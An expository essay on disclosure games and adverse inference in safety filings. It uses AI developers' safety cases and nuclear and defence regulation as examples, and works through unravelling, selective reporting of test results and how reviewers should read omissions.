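# Persuasion by partial disclosure: safety filings whose completeness cannot be verified

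## What can a safety filing prove, and what can it not?

In many industries, a company that wants to run a hazardous system must first argue in writing that the system is safe enough, and a regulator or auditor must read the argument before anyone decides whether to allow it. The company holds most of the evidence and chooses what to send. Suppose the developer of an AI system files ten favourable test reports. The regulator checks the logs and signatures, reruns two of the tests, and concludes that all ten reports are genuine. It still cannot tell whether the developer ran ten tests and passed them all or ran eleven and withheld a failure, because it would receive the same ten reports either way.

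In this section, the filer is the developer and the reviewer is the regulator or auditor. Economists study such situations as disclosure games, and call the filer the sender or agent and the reviewer the receiver or principal. The filer's pool is everything relevant that it holds, whether or not the filing includes it. The reviewer sees only the filing and has to reason about what else the pool might contain.

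### The safety case

A safety filing often takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under the standard definition, from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS Online, 2024), the case must also be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

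In Britain's nuclear industry, the safety case has legal force. Installing or operating a nuclear installation requires a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and a standard condition of the licence requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case, as ONR's consultation draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) explains. The operator writes and owns the case, a point ONR repeated in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). ONR's guide for inspectors, *Safety cases* (June 2026), describes a trail of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion about safety, for example that the fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products in normal operation and in anticipated faults. Arguments are the reasoning that connects the claim to the facts. Evidence is the facts themselves: calculations,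 test results, operating experience and data on how people perform. Inspectors sample the case rather than check every page, and look hardest where the hazard is large or the technology is new. Their judgement influences whether the operator may go on to the next stage, such as construction or operation.

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, have borrowed the idea. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the case, an internal or external party reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator uses it to make decisions such as whether to release the system. The system is presumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. The paper divides a case into an objective, arguments, evidence, and a scope outside which the case does not hold. In its example, the objective is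 to keep the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it lacks certain dangerous capabilities. The evidence includes evaluation results, the scripts that produced them, and a report from outside testers.

An argument from inability is unusually vulnerable to omissions. Each test that fails to find a dangerous capability supports it a little, but a single test that finds one may refute it, so the filer has most reason to leave out the report that the reviewer most needs. Feakins and colleagues similarly criticize AI safety cases in general for presenting a system as safe because the developer could not find problems with it at deployment. They point out that an aero engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development,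 and that testing is only one step. An argument from design gives a reviewer more to examine than a list of passed tests, although a filer can also be selective about which design records to include.

Read literally, the usual definitions of evidence leave out results that count against a claim. Buhl and colleagues describe the evidence in a safety case as "all evidence sources that support the claims made in the argument", and ONR defines it as the body of facts that substantiates the claims. Elsewhere in its guide, ONR makes up for this by asking for a "balanced" case that openly identifies weaknesses, and it warns inspectors about a "good news culture" in which people writing safety cases underplay difficulties or argue them away. But inspectors can hold the operator to that standard only for weaknesses they know of or can find.

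### What hard evidence proves

Any filer can write "Our system is safe", whatever its tests showed. Forgery aside, a filer can produce a test log showing particular behaviour only if its system behaved that way. *Hotelling Lectures* (Lipman, 2023), a course on evidence in games, defines evidence as hard information that establishes facts regardless of anyone's incentives. The holder of hard evidence in this sense can withhold it but cannot forge it.

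In Lipman's model, let *t* be the filer's type, meaning everything it privately knows and holds, and let *M(t)* be the set of messages that a filer of type *t* can send. A message *m* proves only that the filer is one of the types that can send *m*. In Lipman's example, someone who can play the piano can prove it by playing, but someone who cannot play has no way to prove that, because a pianist can also choose not to play. Any type of filer can make an unsupported assertion, so the assertion rules out none of them.

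Test reports fit the model directly. A filer with the pool *P* can show any part *S* of it and cannot show a report that is not in it. When *S* arrives, the reviewer learns that

*S* ⊆ *P*,

that is, the pool contains at least these reports. Every larger pool remains possible, since its holder could have sent the same *S*. Lipman puts the point in terms of cash: a person with $20 can prove that he has at least $10 by laying it on the table, but he can never prove that he has no more hidden. Hidden cash makes its owner richer than he looks. With safety tests the concealment usually runs the other way, since a filer who wants approval has little reason to hide a pass.

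Witnesses in court swear to tell the whole truth and nothing but the truth. Ten authentic reports are nothing but the truth, but they are the whole truth only if the filing is complete, meaning that it contains every relevant item the filer holds. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024), which studies persuasion by the choice of true facts, quotes Wittgenstein's similar line that the world is determined by the facts, "and by these being all the facts". The paper also notes that leaving things out is often innocent. An employer may ask for no more than three letters of recommendation, and a reviewer with limited time may also ask for a selection.

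A filer can always submit all its test results, but it ordinarily cannot prove that it has done so. It can prove that a test took place by providing a record of it, and the reviewer can often repeat the test. But to prove that it ran no other tests, the filer would have to account for every occasion on which it could have run one, and a developer can run software on its own machines and delete the output. A signed declaration that the filing is complete is only another assertion, and its credibility depends on the penalty for a false declaration. A reviewer can check completeness when someone outside the filer's control counts the tests, for instance an independent laboratory that is the only place where the test can run.

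Much of the classical theory assumes what Lipman calls complete provability, meaning that the sender can prove any true statement, including "I have nothing else". Lipman describes this assumption as natural to study but "hardly the most realistic". *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) assumes that the receiver cannot verify whether the sender left data out, or even how much data the sender observed, which is closer to the regulator's position.

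### Three ways to be incomplete

Regulators also use the word "complete", but to describe what a safety case covers rather than whether it discloses every result its author holds. An earlier guide, ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), quoted a principle that a case should be "demonstrably complete for its intended purpose", and the 2026 guide explains completeness as coverage of all activities, modes of operation, faults, hazards, safety measures and legal requirements. A case could cover every hazard and still omit a bad result about one of them. Disclosing every result would not ensure that it covered every hazard. The ten reports may be missing results that the filer withheld, results that it never sought, or hazards that nobody thought of.

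A person with access to a filer's records could in principle find a result that the filing withheld. British defence contracts explicitly separate the records from the filing. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) requires a contractor to record in an "information set" every failure mode it identifies, even those that may turn out to have no bearing on the safety case, and to give an independent safety auditor, if there is one, reasonable access to that set. The auditor can then compare what the contractor recorded with what it argued, but this comparison can't reveal a result that the contractor never recorded.

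A filer that suspects a test would go badly can decline to run it, perhaps for the same reason it would withhold a bad result. There is then no result to find, and a search of the records will reveal at most that a test is missing. In his review of the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan, in which 14 service personnel died, Charles Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases that set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking why hazards might make it unsafe. ONR reprints his list of failings for its inspectors. Theory often leaves out the problem of tests that were never run. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* takes the amount of data that the sender gathers as given, and names the incentive to gather it as an open question. Disclosure rules do affect that incentive, because a filer that must publish whatever it finds has a reason to look less. A filer that stops a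 test halfway because the early figures look bad is both withholding what it has found and avoiding the rest.

A filer cannot conceal a hazard that nobody thought of, so the reviewer learns nothing about it from the filer's silence. The remedy is better methods of searching for hazards. The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to search systematically, from all credible causes, and to consider previously unseen failure modes wherever the technology is new. This is harder for frontier AI. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) stresses that its capabilities emerge unpredictably from training and its behaviour varies with the prompt. The list of things to test for is therefore uncertain.

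The theory of disclosure is mainly about the withheld result, where one side knows something and the other has to guess.

### Odds, equilibrium and commitment

The reviewer's guess needs some arithmetic. Bayes' rule says how far an observation should move a belief, and it is simplest in terms of odds, here the probability that the system is safe divided by the probability that it is unsafe:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

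The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the system is safe than if it is unsafe. Suppose a safe system passes a test 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 60 per cent. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which is weak support for safety. A failure has a ratio of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so it divides the odds that the system is safe by four.

Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a system is safe, and that the test results are independent of one another given whether it is safe. If each pass multiplies the odds of safety by 1.5, ten passes raise them to about 58 to 1, which leaves a chance of roughly 1.7 per cent that the system is unsafe. If an eleventh report, of a failure, lowers the odds to about 14 to 1, that chance rises to about 6.5 per cent. A filing that omits the failure would therefore lead the reviewer to underestimate the risk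 by nearly three-quarters.

The figure of 58 holds only if the filer ran exactly ten tests or would have shown any failures from the others. The reviewer has observed only that the filer showed ten passes, and the probability of that depends on how many tests the filer ran and what it does with bad results. If every filer, safe or unsafe, keeps testing until it has ten passes and files only those, the reviewer is equally likely to see ten passes from either kind. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the ten reports, though genuine, should not change the reviewer's odds.

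So the reviewer needs a view of the filer's strategy, and the filer, in choosing what to show, needs a view of how the reviewer will read it. Game theorists look for an equilibrium: a pair of strategies in which each side does its best given the other's, and the reviewer's beliefs follow from the strategies. A reviewer who takes every filing at face value is not in equilibrium with a filer who wants approval, because the filer would then drop its failures and the reviewer's trust would be mistaken. (Under some conditions silence itself gives the bad news away, an argument that economists call unravelling.)

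The equilibrium also determines what a piece of evidence implies beyond what it proves. Lipman gives the example of a product with several attributes, each high or low, whose seller has time to prove only one. In one equilibrium, the seller picks a high attribute at random, and the buyer learns that at least one attribute is high. In another, the seller goes down a fixed list and proves the first high attribute on it. If the seller proves the fourth, the buyer also learns that the first three are low, which is much more than the buyer would learn from the same proof in the first equilibrium.

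In these examples the reviewer reads the filing first and then does whatever looks best. Commitment is the power to fix a decision rule before the filer chooses what to show, and to keep to it afterwards. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) gives the example of a company that tests a job candidate and binds itself to hire her if she does well. The paper also covers the reverse case, where the sender binds itself in advance to a rule for what it will present, and notes that commitment can leave both parties significantly better off. A regulator's difficulty is keeping the promise. It may announce that it will be lenient about failures that a filer volunteers, and then find, once a filer has volunteered one, that refusing approval looks safer.

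If one of the ten reports had contained bad news, the reviewer would have had to decide how much to count it against the system, given that the filer chose to show it. When a filing contains no bad news, the reviewer has to decide how far to lower the estimate of the system's safety to account for results the filer may have left out. Lowering the estimate for this reason is called adverse inference.

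## When does silence give unfavourable evidence away?

Suppose a regulator knows that an AI developer ran a particular safety test, but the filing omits the result. A good result would have helped the developer and taken almost no effort to include, so the regulator will suspect that the result was bad. Two papers published in 1981 extend this reasoning to show that, under certain conditions, every filer discloses except the one with the worst possible result, an outcome called unravelling.

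### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with boxes of apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many, and the buyers know that he knows. He may be vague or say nothing, but he may not lie. If he says "at least six", buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty.

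The same thing happens with test scores. Suppose a test measures a system's quality exactly on a scale from 0 to 1, all scores are equally likely, and every filer has its score. A reviewer might first treat a silent filer as average, at 0.5. Every filer with a score above 0.5 then gains by disclosing it, so only filers below 0.5 stay silent, and their average is 0.25. Once the reviewer lowers its estimate to 0.25, filers between 0.25 and 0.5 also gain by disclosing, and the average of those still silent falls to 0.125. Each further step halves it again. In equilibrium, the reviewer treats a silent filer as having a score of 0, and only a filer with that score has nothing to gain by disclosing.

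Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result without arguing step by step, for what he calls persuasion games. His examples include a salesman trying to influence a buyer and a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. Since any filer can prove its exact quality, no filer will accept an estimate below its true quality. But in equilibrium the reviewer's estimates are right on average, so if none is too low, none can be too high, and every estimate must be exactly right. The reviewer assumes that anything the filer left out is as unfavourable as possible, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

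The reviewer can reason this way without having dealt with the filer before. Grossman points out that buyers reason from the seller's incentives, so the argument applies even to a new product from a seller they will never meet again. He concluded that where disclosure is free, a law against lying is enough, and a law compelling disclosure adds nothing useful. He also told readers to view this conclusion "with extreme caution", since it fails when disclosure is costly. If the conclusion carried over to safety filings, a regulator could rely on developers to disclose almost every bad result out of self-interest.

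### What the argument needs

Unravelling requires that filers lose little or nothing by disclosing. Suppose a filer loses something by showing a result, perhaps because it reveals a trade secret, and the loss is equivalent to 0.05 on the quality scale. A filer whose score is only slightly above the value the reviewer assigns to silence will then stay silent. If all scores are equally likely, filers below 0.10 stay silent, and the reviewer values silence at their average, 0.05. A filer at 0.10 is indifferent, because its score minus the loss is also 0.05. Lipman traces the idea to a 1983 paper by Verrecchia. When the loss is small, only filers with the worst results stay silent, but those results matter most in a safety filing.

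The filer must also gain from every improvement in the reviewer's estimate. A buyer who can purchase a little more or a little less gives the seller that incentive, but a regulator often has only two verdicts, approval and refusal. Lipman considers a reviewer who approves whenever expected quality is above a fixed standard, which the average filer meets. In one equilibrium, every filer stays silent and the reviewer approves them all. The best filer could raise the reviewer's estimate by proving its quality, but it would gain nothing because it already has approval, so the chain of disclosures never starts.

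Adding a few grades to the verdict doesn't guarantee full disclosure. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which quality is uniform on 0 to 1 and a buyer wants a premium bundle only if she expects quality of at least 0.75. She could also buy the basic product, but the seller earns nothing on it. Whenever quality is 0.5 or more, the seller reports only that it is at least 0.5. The buyer then expects quality of exactly 0.75 and buys the bundle, so a product of quality 0.5 gets a verdict meant for one of 0.75. These games also have equilibria with full disclosure, in which the reviewer assumes the worst about any vague report. With a coarse verdict, the outcome can depend on how both sides expect vague reports to be read.

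The reviewer also has to draw the right conclusion from silence, which people in experiments often fail to do. And it has to know that the filer holds the result. Milgrom acknowledges that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests making the number of items uncertain and impossible to verify, but doesn't explore that case.

### When the filer may have nothing to show

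Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move the share price if released but wouldn't affect earnings, such as forecasts of annual earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager knows anything, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2016) gives the example of a professor negotiating his salary with a dean, who wants to pay him what he is worth. There is a 50 per cent chance that the professor has no evidence of his worth, in which case he is worth 60 on average, a 25 per cent chance that he can prove he is worth 90, and a 25 per cent chance that he has evidence that he is worth only 30. He shows good evidence and earns 90, but hides bad evidence. Two-thirds of silent professors therefore have no evidence and one-third are hiding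 bad evidence, so the dean pays silent professors 50. The professor worth 30 gains 20 by hiding his evidence, while the professor with no evidence is paid 10 less than his average worth because he cannot prove that he has none.

When quality is continuous, the same reasoning produces a cutoff. Let quality again be uniform on 0 to 1. With probability *p*, independent of its quality, the filer holds a result that proves its quality exactly, and otherwise it holds nothing. The reviewer estimates the expected quality given what it sees, and the filer wants that estimate to be as high as possible.

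Let *x* be the reviewer's estimate after silence. A filer with a result above *x* does better by showing it, and a filer with a result below *x* does better by withholding it. So *x* is both the value of silence and the cutoff for disclosure. To find it, divide the silent filers into two groups:

- Filers with no result make up a share 1 − *p* of all filers, and their average quality is 1/2.
- Filers withholding a result make up a share *px* of all filers, and their average quality is *x*/2.

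The reviewer cannot tell the groups apart, so its estimate must be their weighted average:

*x* = [(1 − *p*) × 1/2 + *px* × *x*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *px*].

Multiplying both sides by the denominator, doubling and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

*px*² + 2(1 − *p*)*x* − (1 − *p*) = 0.

Its positive solution is

*x* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*.

If *p* is 0.5, the square root is about 0.707, and *x* is (0.707 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.41. If *p* is 0.9, *x* is (0.316 − 0.1)/0.9, or 0.24. If *p* is 0.99, *x* is (0.1 − 0.01)/0.99, or 0.09. The formula also gives the sizes of the two groups.

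| Chance that the filer holds a result | Cutoff and value of silence | Silent filers, as a share of all filers | Withholders, as a share of silent filers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Repeating the earlier steps with *p* at 0.5 shows why the unravelling stops. If the reviewer starts by assuming that silent filers have an average quality of 0.5, filers with results below 0.5 withhold them, and the average for all silent filers falls to 0.417. Filers with results between 0.417 and 0.5 then disclose them, and the average falls to 0.414, where it settles. When every filer had a result, each round of disclosure halved the average. Here, filers with no result have to stay silent however low the reviewer's estimate goes, and their average quality of 0.5 keeps the overall average from falling further.

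### How large should the adverse inference be?

In this model, the right estimate after silence lies between 0.5, where a reviewer who ignored the silence would leave it, and 0, where one who assumed the worst would put it. The estimate falls as the chance that the result exists rises. The adverse inference, measured as the drop from 0.5, is 0.09 when that chance is 50 per cent, 0.26 when it is 90 per cent and 0.41 when it is 99 per cent. The estimate falls fastest near certainty, so a rise in the chance from 90 to 99 per cent lowers it by 0.15, more than a rise from 0 to 50 per cent does. The reviewer would have to be about 99.99 per cent sure that the result exists for the estimate to fall to 0.01.

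Readers are right to assume the worst from silence in one special case, when the filer certainly holds the result and the other conditions for unravelling are met. They are right to ignore silence in another, when the filer has no choice about disclosure. Lipman describes a model by Shin in which a firm's news may come out regardless of what its manager wants. Silence then has no effect on the share price, but it lowers the price if the manager decides what to release.

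Many safety tests give only a pass or a fail, which makes the adverse inference easier to express as a likelihood ratio. In the earlier example, a safe system passes the test 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 60 per cent. A filer that ran the test discloses a pass and withholds a failure. If there is an even chance that the filer ran it, the probability of silence is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 for a safe system and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 for an unsafe one. The likelihood ratio of silence is 0.55/0.70, or about 0.79. It falls to 0.41 if the chance that the filer ran the test is 0.9, and to 0.27 if it is 0.99. At 0.99, a missing result is almost as strong evidence against safety as a disclosed failure, whose ratio is 0.25, while at 0.5 it is weak evidence. After silence, a reviewer who started at even odds would put the chance that the system is safe at 44 per cent if the chance of testing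 was 0.5, and at 21 per cent if it was 0.99.

Other evidence in the filing limits how much one missing result can matter. If that evidence places quality between 0.6 and 0.8, with every value equally likely, the same formula applies to this narrower range. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the missing result exists, the reviewer should lower its estimate from 0.70 to about 0.65.

The value of silence also changes when the reviewer learns something from another source. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, considered investors who hear bad news about a firm independently. If the manager then releases information that is less bad than they feared, they can conclude that he had been withholding it. In the uniform model with *p* = 0.5, a filer with a result of 0.3 withholds it because silence is worth 0.41. Suppose an outside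 tester then proves that quality is no higher than 0.6. The value of silence falls to 0.6 × 0.41, or about 0.25, so the filer now gains by disclosing its 0.3. Unless the filer has only just obtained the result, disclosing it now reveals that the original filing was incomplete. A regulator who receives a reassuring old test report soon after an incident therefore has reason to ask whether the company has other undisclosed results.

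### Required and optional tests

The same gap in two filings can justify different conclusions. If a rule requires a test before anyone may apply for approval, and nearly every applicant complies, the chance that an applicant holds the result might be 0.99. If the test is optional and half of developers run it, the chance is 0.5. With nothing else to go on, silence is worth 0.09 when the test is required and 0.41 when it is optional. Requiring a test therefore makes a missing result more informative, even if the rule doesn't specify how the regulator will treat the omission. The effect weakens as compliance falls. If one applicant in ten skips the required test, silence is worth 0.24, although the regulator can also act directly on the breach.

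A regulator can get part of the same effect by asking questions. Grossman argues that if a buyer cares about a few specific facts, he can ask the seller for them, and unravelling follows. He allows that a general duty to disclose may help when a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask", as with the many possible defects of a house. If the regulator asks about a named test, a filer that ran it must produce the result, refuse to answer or lie. In many settings, lying is riskier than omitting information. Hart and colleagues note that in financial markets disclosing false information is a crime, while the law sometimes permits a firm to withhold information and outsiders often cannot detect the withholding. But if the filer truthfully answers that it never ran the test, the regulator still has no result.

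### Assuming the worst about every gap

If a test is optional and half of filers run it, a cautious regulator who treats every missing result as the worst possible one seriously misjudges the silent filers. Seventy-one per cent of them have no result to hide, and the average quality of all silent filers is 0.41. The regulator cannot defend an estimate of 0 as a precaution against filers more cunning than the model allows, because 0.41 is the lowest average that silent filers can have, given *p*, under any rule for choosing what to withhold. The average would rise if filers with results above 0.41 also stayed silent, or if filers with results below 0.41 disclosed them.

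Another argument for the position is that approving a dangerous system does far more harm than refusing a safe one. That difference is a good reason to set a demanding standard for approval, but it doesn't change what a regulator should infer from the silence. A regulator who raises the standard and also lowers their estimate of the system's safety because of it counts the same concern twice.

The best defence of assuming the worst is practical. Once a standard is high enough, the exact estimate stops affecting the verdict. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and filers whose results meet the standard show them. The regulator should then refuse a silent filer if the standard is above 0.24, as would a regulator who assumed the worst. The two approaches disagree only when the standard is lower than that, and safety standards are rarely so lenient. Assuming the worst also spares the regulator from estimating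 *p*. The filer knows whether it ran the test, and a filer with a bad result has every reason to make the regulator think the test was unlikely to have been run. Under a pass-or-fail verdict, filers who expect the regulator to read silence harshly also can't all keep quiet and rely on their average to pass.

This defence works best for a test that the regulator has required and that any filer can run. An honest filer with no result can then avoid the penalty by running the test. In the model, having no result is unrelated to quality. But if filers with weak systems are more likely to avoid a test, then even those with no result to hide are worse than average, and the right estimate is lower than the formula gives.

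But a regulator that assumed the worst about every conceivable gap could never approve anything. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades privately for a period before it seeks outside investors. The investors don't know when that period began, so however long a record of returns the manager shows them, he may have cut off an earlier stretch of losses. Similarly, there is always another test that an AI developer might have run. A regulator that wants to assume the worst about missing results therefore has to specify in advance which results it expects to see.

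## How much do favourable results prove when the filer picked them?

Most filings contain many results, and a filer that has more results than it discloses can choose which ones to include. The reviewer then has to judge the disclosed results by how many the filer had to choose from, as well as by their content.

Suppose a safe system passes a test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.5, and repeated results are independent given the system's safety. If the filer ran the test once and would have shown the result either way, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If the filer instead runs the test five times and shows one pass whenever it gets any, the chance of seeing a pass is 1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999 for a safe system and 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.969 for an unsafe one. The ratio is then only 1.03, so the pass is almost no evidence of safety. Three passes from a filer that ran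 exactly three tests have a ratio of 0.9³/0.5³ = 5.83. A reviewer who starts at even odds would think the system is safe with probability 64 per cent after the single pass, 51 per cent after the pass picked from five, and 85 per cent after three out of three.

### Showing the best K of N

Milgrom studied this kind of selection in a variant of his persuasion game. A salesman has *N* pieces of data about a product, but the buyer can take in only *K* of them. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the *K* most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the unreported pieces are no better than the worst one reported.

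When a filer shows only its best results, the weakest one shown sets an upper limit on the hidden ones. If a developer has ten test scores, each out of 100, and shows its best three as 95, 93 and 60, the regulator can conclude that the other seven are 60 or lower. If the three are 95, 93 and 91, the other seven could be anything up to 91.

In this model both sides know *N* and *K*. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), which also tests the model in the laboratory, shows that for a given pool the filing becomes more informative as *K* rises. Suppose the filer has ten results from the pass-or-fail test, and a regulator who starts at even odds judges the system safe only if the filer fills every available place with a pass. If the regulator saves time by asking for only the three best results, nearly every safe system qualifies, but so do 95 per cent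 of unsafe ones, and the regulator is right 53 per cent of the time, little better than a coin toss. If it asks for the eight best, 93 per cent of safe systems and only 5 per cent of unsafe ones qualify, and it is right 94 per cent of the time.

### Why a larger pool can make a filing more informative

Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, consider a filer that can show one result, either good or bad. They found that limiting the filer's choice makes disclosure more informative in some circumstances but not all. As Farina and colleagues describe the finding, the filing does not necessarily become steadily less informative as the filer gets more results to choose from.

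How much a selected pass proves depends on the difficulty of the test. The next table compares the test used so far with a harder one, which safe systems pass 40 per cent of the time and unsafe systems pass 10 per cent of the time. The filer shows one pass if it has any. The reviewer starts at even odds that the system is safe, then judges it safe if it sees a pass and unsafe if it doesn't.

| Tests in the pool | Correct judgements, easier test | Correct judgements, harder test |
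|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 65% |
| 2 | 62% | 73% |
| 4 | 53% | 76% |
| 10 | 50% | 67% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |

With one attempt at the harder test, most safe systems fail, so the reviewer wrongly rejects them. With four attempts, 87 per cent of safe systems pass at least once, compared with 34 per cent of unsafe ones. A filer with no pass after four attempts is therefore much more likely to have an unsafe system than a filer with no pass after one. With 50 attempts, almost every unsafe system also has a pass, so the reviewer learns nothing from the filing. Extra attempts at the easier test don't bring the same initial gain, because safe systems usually pass it the first time.

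The outcome can differ when results are scores on a continuous scale. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a larger pool with the same number of random ones. Which are more informative depends on how the noise in the results is distributed. An earlier version of the paper (2018) shows that selection makes results more accurate when the reviewer anticipates it and the noise is normal, and less accurate under some other distributions.

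Suppose each score equals the system's true quality plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten scores overstates quality by 1.54 on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.59, because the highest of ten draws varies less than a single draw. A reviewer who knows there were ten scores can subtract 1.54 and get a better estimate than one random score would give, though the average of all ten would be better still, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The best of 100 has a standard deviation of 0.43, so the estimate keeps improving as the pool grows. Pass-or-fail results can't improve this way, because once nearly every filer can show a pass, no higher result can separate safe systems from unsafe ones. Farina and colleagues prove that when *K* is fixed and results take only a limited set of values, the information in the filing falls to zero as the pool grows.

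To correct for selection when the noise is normal, a reviewer must know how many scores the filer chose from. The best of 100 scores overstates quality by an average of 2.51 standard deviations of the noise. A reviewer who thought the filer had ten scores would subtract only 1.54, leaving an error of almost 1, which is more than twice the standard deviation of the best of 100 scores.

### Showing the passes and hiding the failures

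Milgrom's filer leaves out results because the reviewer's attention is limited. In *Disclosures and Asset Returns* (Shin 2003), the filer may show as much as it likes, but the reviewer is unsure how much the filer knows. *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift* (Shin 2006) restates the model, in which a firm has *N* projects that each succeed with probability *r*. By the time the firm's manager reports, he has learned each project's outcome with probability *θ*, and the outcomes are hard evidence.

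Full disclosure is not an equilibrium, because investors who took the report at face value would treat a hidden failure as an undecided project, so the manager would gain by hiding failures. In the equilibrium Shin considers most natural, the manager follows a "sanitization strategy" of showing every success and no failures. Shin describes this as a caricature of how managers use their discretion, and notes that more complicated equilibria exist.

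A reviewer can work out how to treat the missing items. An item is missing either because it failed, which has probability 1 − *r*, or because it succeeded and the filer doesn't know yet, which has probability *r*(1 − *θ*). The chance that a missing item is a success is therefore

*q* = *r*(1 − *θ*) / (1 − *rθ*).

Disclosed successes are weaker evidence about the remaining safeguards when the filer knows more of the outcomes. Suppose a system has ten safeguards, each of which works with probability 0.8, and a filing proves that six work. A reviewer who ignored the filer's selection of results would expect 3.2 of the other four to work as well. If the filer knows the outcome for half of all safeguards, *q*, the probability that an undisclosed safeguard works, is 0.67, and the reviewer should expect 2.7 of the four to work. If the filer knows 90 per cent of the outcomes, *q* is 0.29 and the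 expected number is 1.1.

This scepticism also applies to claims of the form "at least this good". In the lecture slides *Module 4*, Xu Jiang (2025) works through an earlier model by Shin, in which quality has several levels and a separate test shows whether the system reaches each one. Suppose there are six equally likely levels, and the filer holds each test result with probability 0.5 and shows only passes. The filing proves that the system reaches level 3 and contains no higher pass. A level 4 system would produce this filing only if the filer lacked the level 4 result, which has a probability of 0.5. For a level 5 system the filer must lack two results, with probability 0.25, and for a level 6 system three, with probability 0.125. The chance that the system is exactly at level 3 is therefore 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125), or 53 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if the reader took the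 filing at face value and treated levels 3 to 6 as equally likely. If the filer were certain to hold every result, the chance would be 100 per cent, as with Grossman's boxes of apples.

### When the reviewer does not know the size of the pool

In Shin's model, the reviewer at least knows how many projects there are. A regulator often doesn't know this, which changes the conclusions considerably.

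This example uses the earlier test, with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.5. Each filer has either three results or ten, with equal probability, whether or not its system is safe. The reviewer knows these odds but not how many results a particular filer has. The reviewer receives three passes and no failures.

First, assume that every filer shows all its passes. Three passes then come either from a pool of three with no failures or from a pool of ten with exactly seven failures. The probabilities are:

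- For a safe system, 0.9³ = 0.729 with the small pool and 120 × 0.9³ × 0.1⁷ = 0.000009 with the large one.
- For an unsafe system, 0.5³ = 0.125 with the small pool and 120 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.117 with the large one.

The two pools are equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is (0.729 + 0.000009)/(0.125 + 0.117) = 3.01. The possibility of a large pool has already reduced this ratio from 5.83.

However, filers would not go on showing all their passes. If a filer with seven passes out of ten shows all seven, it reveals that it has a pool of ten and is hiding three failures. Each pass multiplies the odds by 1.8 and each failure by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the ratio for seven passes and three failures is 1.8⁷ × 0.2³ = 0.49. By showing only three passes, this filer could be mistaken for one with a small pool and get a ratio of 3.01. Filers with four, five or six passes gain even more by doing the same. A filer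 with eight passes would not gain, because the ratio for eight passes and two failures is 1.8⁸ × 0.2² = 4.41.

When all filers with three to seven passes out of ten show just three, the probability that the large pool produces this filing rises to 0.070 for a safe system and 0.891 for an unsafe one. The ratio becomes

(0.729 + 0.070) / (0.125 + 0.891) = 0.79.

This is an equilibrium if the reviewer assumes that anyone who shows four to seven passes has exactly that many. A filer with seven passes still prefers 0.79 to 0.49, and one with eight still prefers 4.41. Showing only two passes is worth 0.58, so a filer with three would not gain by withholding one. None of these filers would gain by also showing failures.

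| Passes shown | Ratio if these were the whole pool | Ratio in equilibrium | Chance of safety, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.24 | 0.58 | 37% |
| 3 | 5.83 | 0.79 | 44% |
| 8 | 110 | 4.41 | 82% |
| 9 | 198 | 39.7 | 98% |
| 10 | 357 | 357 | 99.7% |

A filing that shows three genuine passes and no failures should make the reviewer slightly less confident that the system is safe, because filers with several failures can send an identical filing by omitting them. This hurts filers that ran only three tests, passed them all and disclosed everything. Their results deserve a likelihood ratio of 5.83 but get 0.79.

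### Expecting more evidence

The result depends on how likely the reviewer thinks the large pool is. If the chance of ten tests is 10 per cent, three passes are worth 3.29 in equilibrium. At 20 per cent they are worth 2.15, and above about 42 per cent they count against the system.

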